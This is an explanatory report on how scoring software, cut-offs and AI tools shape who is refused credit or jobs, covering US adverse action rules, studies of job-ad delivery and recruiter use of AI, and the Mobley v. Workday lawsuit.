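### Who has to explain a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires creditors to explain a refusal, whatever software they used. The reasons must be specific and must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer loans, quotes this wording from the regulation in its *Circular 2023-03* (2023).

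If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied it. Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice*, a consumer guide, adds that the notice should make clear this company did not make the decision. American law thus starts from the position that SCHUFA argued unsuccessfully in the European court. Yet an American applicant is less likely to fall into the gap that worried the court, because the lender can't refuse to explain the score on the grounds that it is another company's secret. The lender has to get an explanation from its supplier or use a model it understands.

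CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered lenders that use complex algorithms, and JD Supra (2022) warned lenders at the time that using a third party's model would not exempt them from the law. The bureau's 2023 circular added that a lender can't select the closest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real reason for its decision.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with many other documents, on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders must still give accurate reasons for a refusal, because that duty comes from the Act and Regulation B. The bureau amended the regulation in April 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) doesn't list refusal notices among the three main changes. However, lenders can no longer look to the bureau's circulars to learn how the duty applies to a neural network, and they may reasonably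 expect less enforcement.

One of the three changes matters a great deal for cut-offs. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a lending policy could be discriminatory, even without intent, if it harmed a protected group more than others and the lender couldn't justify it. The amended regulation, which took effect on 21 July 2026, says that the Act provides no such test. Fair-housing groups and two companies had sued in May, but they didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, and the last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). On 29 October, two other organisations filed the lawsuit that Rouzer describes.

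The effects test was well suited to challenging specification. A manager who raises a cut-off from 620 to 660 probably has no view about race, so a law against intentional discrimination won't apply to her, even if the change does little for the lender and leads it to refuse many more Black applicants.

Refusal notices direct attention to the applicant rather than to the lender's choice of cut-off. Suppose a woman with a score of 640 applies the day after the cut-off rises above her score. Her notice might list high card balances and a short credit history. Both reasons are true, but they were also true before the change, when she would have got the loan. Regulation B doesn't accept "you missed our qualifying score" as a sufficient reason, which usually helps applicants because the lender has to say what lowered the score. But the notice need not mention the higher cut-off, which is the one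 fact that changed her outcome.

Colorado's new AI law, due to start in January, will go further by requiring banks to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). That should help people with errors in their files, but not the woman with 640, whose file has none.

### Comparing the score, the cut-off and the underwriter

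On this evidence, a lender's rules probably change more approvals than the scoring model or the underwriter does. Moving from a lenient mortgage lender to a strict one changed the decision for at least 13 in 100 applicants with similar files, while making the software's decision final would have changed it for about 9 in 100. A better scoring model had little effect on the gap in refusals, though it may have changed which applicants got loans.

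These numbers aren't perfectly comparable because the first contrasts the two ends of the market and the second is an average. "Strictness" could include the habits of a lender's underwriters as well as its written rules, and the 9 per cent includes overlays and failed document checks. Lenders could separate these by recording which rule, if any, decided each case. For car loans and trade credit, the experiments measured profit, defaults and the size of credit lines, so they are better evidence of whether people or machines lend well than of who gets to borrow.

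The cut-off example also assumed that the lender knew how many refused applicants would have repaid, but real lenders see repayments only from people they lend to. A lender could estimate the number by approving a random sample of applicants just below its cut-off. If 15 per cent of them would default, a sample of 200 would probably show a rate between 10 and 20 per cent, and would cost the lender about $70,000 on the example's original figures. About 30 of the borrowers would end up with a default on their records, so the lender should tell everyone in the sample the odds before they sign.

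## Hiring: adverts, shortlists, interviews and offers

A lender can test its cut-off by making a few hundred extra loans to applicants below it, but an employer with one vacancy can't hire a sample of the people it turned down. Researchers have therefore mostly studied separate stages of hiring. Some have measured who sees an advert and others whom recruiters contact, but few have followed applicants as far as a job.

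Suppose a woman is looking for work in a call centre. Whether she gets a job depends on these steps:

1. An employer describes the job, sets the requirements and chooses its software's settings.
2. A platform shows her the advert or doesn't, or a recruiter looks for people like her in a database of CVs.
3. If she applies, a recruiter or a program screens her application.
4. A person or a program interviews her.
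5. A manager decides whether to offer her the job.
6. The employer sends her an offer or a rejection.

The interview doesn't fit neatly into any of the six stages, because it gathers facts that then go into a score or a recommendation.

### Who sees the advert

An employer that advertises on Facebook chooses an audience, but the platform chooses which members of that audience see the advert. It runs an auction for each free slot on a person's screen and favours adverts it predicts the person will click. If women have clicked on supermarket adverts more often than men, the platform will tend to show supermarket jobs to women, even if the supermarket wants applicants of both sexes.

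For *Discrimination through Optimization*, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski, Miranda Bogen and colleagues (2019) bought real job adverts and gave them all the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and 72 per cent white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 per cent female, and adverts for taxi companies reached one that was 75 per cent Black.

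These figures don't prove that Facebook treated equally qualified people differently, because more men than women may have been qualified for lumber work. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann (2021) dealt with that objection in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They paired adverts for jobs that needed similar qualifications at companies with different mixes of men and women, such as delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more are women. Facebook showed the Domino's advert to a larger share of men. They found no such skew on LinkedIn.

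Both studies predate changes in how Meta, which owns Facebook, delivers adverts. A 2019 settlement with civil rights groups stopped US employers from targeting job adverts by age, sex or postcode, but it restricted only what advertisers could choose. After settling with the US Justice Department over housing adverts in 2022, Meta built a system that compares the people who have seen an advert with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts later bids to narrow differences in sex and estimated race. Meta said it would extend this system to job adverts in the United States. The 2022 settlement didn't cover other countries, and in February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminated by sex.

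None of these studies followed anyone from an advert to a job. A man who never sees an advert for a cashier's job on Facebook may find the job on another site, or may not have wanted it. The studies show that software can change who hears about a job without the employer knowing, but not how many people miss out on work because of it.

### Searching 180,000 CVs

Recruiters also look for people who haven't applied. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, they search a database of more than 180,000 CVs using keywords and filters. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of 100 people it recommends for the job. They can work through this list or skip it and search.

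In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Mesut Kaya of Jobindex and Toine Bogers studied 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters made about 1.35 million contacts, or 23 per job. That is roughly seven contacts for every CV in the database, so they must have contacted many people repeatedly.

The study measured gender balance by dividing the rate at which recruiters contacted women by the rate at which they contacted men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. If women received 8 contacts per 100 online CVs and men received 10, the ratio would be 0.8, which US regulators have used as a rough warning level. Jobindex stopped asking for people's gender in 2021, so the researchers inferred it from first names where they had to.

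| Group of people | Recruiter skipped the AI's list | AI alone | Recruiter used the AI's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's 100 recommendations | – | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| The top of the AI's list | – | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| People the recruiter saw in the results | 0.69 | – | 0.73 |
| People whose details the recruiter opened | 0.69 | – | 0.78 |
| People the recruiter contacted | 0.81 | – | 0.85 |
| Number of jobs | 21,695 | 58,765 | 37,070 |

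"AI alone" is hypothetical, because Jobindex never let the software contact anyone. "The top of the list" means the first names on it, as many as the recruiter contacted for that job. If Jobindex had contacted those people automatically, the ratio would have been 0.70.

When recruiters used the list, the people they picked from it had a ratio of 0.79, and those they found afterwards through their own searches had a ratio of 0.88. Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the most balanced results, and that looking at the list first somehow improves later searches.

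Recruiters chose when to use the list, though, often according to the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill, so the two groups of jobs may have differed from the start. The AI's own lists offer a check on this, because the same program made lists for both groups. Its 100 recommendations had a ratio of 0.66 where recruiters used the list and 0.64 over all jobs, which implies about 0.61 where they skipped it. That gap of nearly 0.05 is slightly larger than the 0.04 advantage of recruiters who used the list over those who worked alone. The same calculation for the top of the list gives a gap of 0.03.

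These are rough figures, because averages of monthly ratios don't combine exactly. But they suggest that recruiters tended to use the list for jobs that suited more of the women in the database, and this could explain most or all of the apparent benefit of combining people and AI. (The text of the study gives that benefit as 0.063, but this is the difference for people whom recruiters found by searching after seeing the list.)

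The evidence that recruiters corrected the software is stronger, because it comes from the same jobs. Where recruiters used the list, its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71, and the candidates they picked from it had a ratio of 0.79. The recruiters made these picks without seeing names, photos or dates of birth, which Jobindex hides. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have wanted a more diverse shortlist, consciously or not, and that the software may have learned its preferences from the years when recruiters could see photos and names.

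A low ratio doesn't show that recruiters treated equally qualified people differently, because the measure counts every CV online. A recruiter who mostly fills plumbing jobs would score below 1 even if she treated every plumber alike. Kaya and Bogers partly addressed this by comparing women and men within 87 occupational categories. Recruiters contacted women at a higher rate than men in only 13 of them. In childcare, where women had 64 per cent of the CVs, the ratio was 0.73. Qualifications can still differ within a category, but differences between occupations don't fully explain the low ratios.

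The study also ends before anyone is hired. About 15 per cent of contacts led to a positive reply, 14 per cent to a negative one and 71 per cent to no reply. Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs, so it's unclear whether a more balanced list of contacts led to more women being hired.

### Which rejected applicants a person sees

Employers can use the same software to screen applicants in ways that leave people with very different amounts of control. In *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang of Umeå University in Sweden examined a tool that a municipality was thinking of buying. It interviews applicants by text chat, scores each answer without using their CVs, and ranks the applicants. The vendor accepts that the tool counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

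For senior posts, the municipality's recruiter and hiring manager each graded every CV on a four-point scale, then met to draw up a shortlist. Shortlisted candidates took a personality test and had an interview, and the manager chose one after checking references. The researchers interviewed staff and the vendor for more than ten hours and worked out three ways to fit the software into this process.

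| Version | What the software would do | Whom people would consider |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Collect applications and check mandatory requirements | Everyone who meets the requirements |
| Middle | Also replace the two sets of grades with its own scores and ranking | Everyone who meets the requirements, in the software's order |
| Full | Also apply a cut-off to the ranking | Only those above the cut-off |

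In the full version, applicants below the cut-off would be "unseen by any human assessor". Even the minimal version would reject some people unseen, because the software would drop anyone who failed a mandatory requirement. That may be harmless when an applicant lacks a required nursing licence, but less so when they have misread the question.

The middle version is harder to judge. The people at the meeting could still pick anyone, but they would no longer arrive with opinions formed by reading the CVs. They could accept the software's ranking with no effort, but to depart from it they would have to go through an applicant's detailed scores. Brännström and colleagues therefore expect the rejections to reflect the software's ranking more than they would in the minimal version. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on real meetings.

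In the old process, nobody recorded why the meeting preferred one applicant to another, so the human resources manager couldn't reconstruct a decision afterwards. In the middle version, the software's records would let the human resources manager reconstruct part of it. But in the full version, the hiring manager would still be formally accountable for rejecting applicants below the cut-off, without the information to judge whether she could take responsibility for those rejections.

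The assessment also found that the vendor sent some applicants' answers to human scorers without telling the municipality which ones. Those scorers considered earlier answers when marking later ones, whereas the software marked each answer separately, so the same total could mean different things. If a rejected applicant appealed because excellent answers had received low marks, the person handling the appeal could see the answers and the marks but not who or what had given the marks.

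Both organisations later fixed part of this. The municipality began recording its informal decisions, and the vendor had to disclose which applicants had been scored by people.

Brännström co-owns the firm that assessed the tool before the municipality used it. The assessment identifies the rejections that each version would allow but doesn't count any real ones. Still, the comparison supports the view that specification matters a great deal, since the municipality could leave hundreds of applications unread by changing only one setting in the software.

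### An AI interviewer and a human decision

*Voice AI in Firms*, by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025), came much closer to a real substitution test. In a field experiment, they randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

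Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by people, 18 per cent more likely to start work and 17 per cent more likely to be in the job 30 days later. The number who started and the number who stayed rose by almost the same proportion, so the additional recruits were apparently about as likely as the others to last a month. Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI.

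One reason, the transcripts suggest, is that the AI's interviews drew out more information relevant to the job. Recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants the AI had interviewed, but they also put more weight on those applicants' standardised test results, so they didn't simply accept what the AI produced.

This result counts against the view that only recommendation or approval matters. The AI asked questions but did not propose or reject anyone for a job, and the same recruiters still made different decisions because they had different information.

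The extra offers probably depended on how many people the employer could hire. A company that needs large numbers of customer service staff can take on everyone suitable, so better interviews lead to more offers. Where the number of vacancies is fixed, better interviews can only change who fills them. Thirty days is also a short time to judge a recruit. The experiment covered only people who had reached an interview, and it doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had also made the hiring decisions.

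### What recruiters think they control

Recruiters often say they make the final decision, and formally they usually do. To find out what this means in practice, Surati, Bellini and Black spent September to December 2025 interviewing 22 people who recruit in the United States about their use of generative AI such as ChatGPT (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026).

The recruiters generally said that AI didn't make decisions or did only minor tasks. But they also described using AI to define a job's qualifications, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call it an "invisible architect" because it shapes what recruiters look for and what they read, before they think they have started deciding.

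Suppose a recruiter asks a language model to draft a posting for an office administrator, and it adds "degree required". She leaves the line in because it looks normal. Every applicant without a degree is at a disadvantage, and she may later reject them herself, sincerely believing that she made the decision. A summary can have a similar effect if it leaves out a remark that would have changed her mind.

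Many recruiters also had little say in whether to use AI. Their managers told them to use it, or they felt they needed it to keep up with applicants who were using it. Several described a loss of skill, which seemed worst among junior recruiters. As recruiters came to trust written applications less, some relied more on general impressions of a candidate, which could allow their own prejudices to affect decisions again. Recruiters reported only small gains in efficiency.

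These are recruiters' accounts of their own work, and the researchers' claim about AI's influence is an interpretation of them. Nobody compared the postings or hires with what the same recruiters would have produced without AI. The researchers also approached only people who already used generative AI for hiring, and recruited 19 of the 22 by messaging 560 people on LinkedIn. The interviews are good evidence of how AI can influence specification, but they can't show how often it changes who gets a job.

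Some experimental evidence supports the worry about effort. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* summarises research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) on recruiters who "fall asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a better AI. Athey and colleagues' model of incentives predicts roughly this result.

### Workday as the employers' agent

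*Mobley v. Workday* is about who should be held responsible for this kind of influence. US employment discrimination laws apply to employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday but not the companies that had rejected him. He argues that those companies delegated part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants to Workday, which made it their agent and therefore directly liable.

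An obvious objection to treating a vendor's hiring program as the employer's agent is that an agent normally acts under the control of the person it works for, and an employer usually can't see how the program ranks people. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that the law requires only a right of control, whether or not the employer uses it. Employers keep that right because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract.

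An employer may have all these rights and still never learn that the software drops good applicants. But the rights may be enough to make the employer accountable, since one that can audit the software and chooses not to is partly to blame for what it fails to find.

According to Law and the Workplace (2024), Judge Lin reasoned that if an employer uses spreadsheet software to sort and filter applicants in a discriminatory way, the software's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She read Mobley's complaint as alleging that Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

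Most hiring software falls between a spreadsheet and a system that rejects applicants automatically. Chang would treat a vendor as an agent if recruiters could reject its recommendations but almost never did. This is close to the European court's test in the SCHUFA case, and both tests have the drawback that the vendor's status depends on how each customer uses the product.

The email that Mobley received at 1:50 a.m. suggests that no person read his application, but it doesn't show whether Workday's software helped to judge him or only applied the employer's criteria. A simple rule written by the employer, such as rejecting anyone who answered "no" to a question about a licence, could also trigger an email in the middle of the night, and the software would then have worked more like the spreadsheet. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the Employee Relations Law Journal, cautioned that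 the parties still had to exchange evidence to test the inference that the rejection was automated.

### Where the case stands

The judge dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims about practices that disadvantage a group, whether or not anyone intended them to.

In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over to sue together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this approval as a low bar. She held that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". Two months later she extended the case to include features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024. According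 to Chang, Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over unintended effects. Two federal appeal courts have held the same. The judge disagreed, and in March Workday sought permission to appeal immediately. In June she let claims under California law continue because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

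By September the plaintiffs were seeking a class action, as Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed them and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny summarises its arguments:

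- For the overwhelming majority of those people, there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them at all.
- Two different companies built the disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer chose its own settings.
- The plaintiffs' own expert declined to give an opinion on whether the software caused the rejections.

These are one side's arguments, and the judge won't hear them until March. But they show how hard it is to prove which stage kept somebody from getting a job. The judge could decide that Workday was the employers' agent and still find that the plaintiffs hadn't shown its software harmed them.

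Since Mobley sued, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law has taken down its guidance on AI hiring (in January 2025), and an executive order has told agencies to give low priority to claims about unintended effects (in April 2025). Lenders' customers lost such claims under an amended regulation, but job applicants can still bring them because Congress wrote them into the Civil Rights Act. Chang argues that the agency theory is equally safe because it rests on the ordinary legal meaning of "agent" rather than on the withdrawn guidance. In contrast to the federal changes, California's rules of October 2025 count as an agent anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions, even through an automated system.

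In January 2026, other applicants sued Eightfold, whose software recommends candidates to recruiters, under a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act also covers reports that employers use to judge job applicants. Before rejecting an applicant because of such a report, an employer must show it to her so that she can dispute any mistakes. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could learn about a bad score while a recruiter can still change the outcome. This could help them more than compensation years later, though it wouldn't help someone a recruiter's search never found.

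### Which stages changed who got a job

The interview experiment is the only study here that measured job outcomes and randomly assigned the interviewing to people or AI. It is therefore the best evidence that automating one step changes outcomes, and automation improved them for the applicants in the experiment. The research on adverts and CV searches covers far more people and an earlier part of the chain, where an omission is hardest to repair, but it measures only who saw an advert or received a message. The stronger evidence on interviews doesn't show that they matter more than search.

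The evidence conflicts on whether reviewers correct an AI's shortlist. Recruiters at Jobindex made the software's choices more balanced between women and men, while participants in the University of Washington experiment largely copied an AI's racial preferences. Jobindex's recruiters do this for a living and can search for other candidates if they dislike the list, whereas the Washington participants had to choose from a fixed set of applicants. People probably correct a shortlist more readily when they can look for someone else, but neither study tested this.

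Researchers also disagree about what AI adds. The recruiters New York University interviewed reported small gains, while the AI interviewer in the Philippines found noticeably more people recruiters wanted to hire. This may be partly because the first group used AI for many loosely defined tasks and judged the benefit themselves.

Jobindex could answer some of these questions with little effort. Its recruiters handled more than 2,000 jobs a month during the study. If the company hid the AI's list for a random half of those jobs and asked each employer who was hired, it would know within a few months whether the list changes who gets a job, and whether recruiters still correct the list when they haven't chosen to use it.
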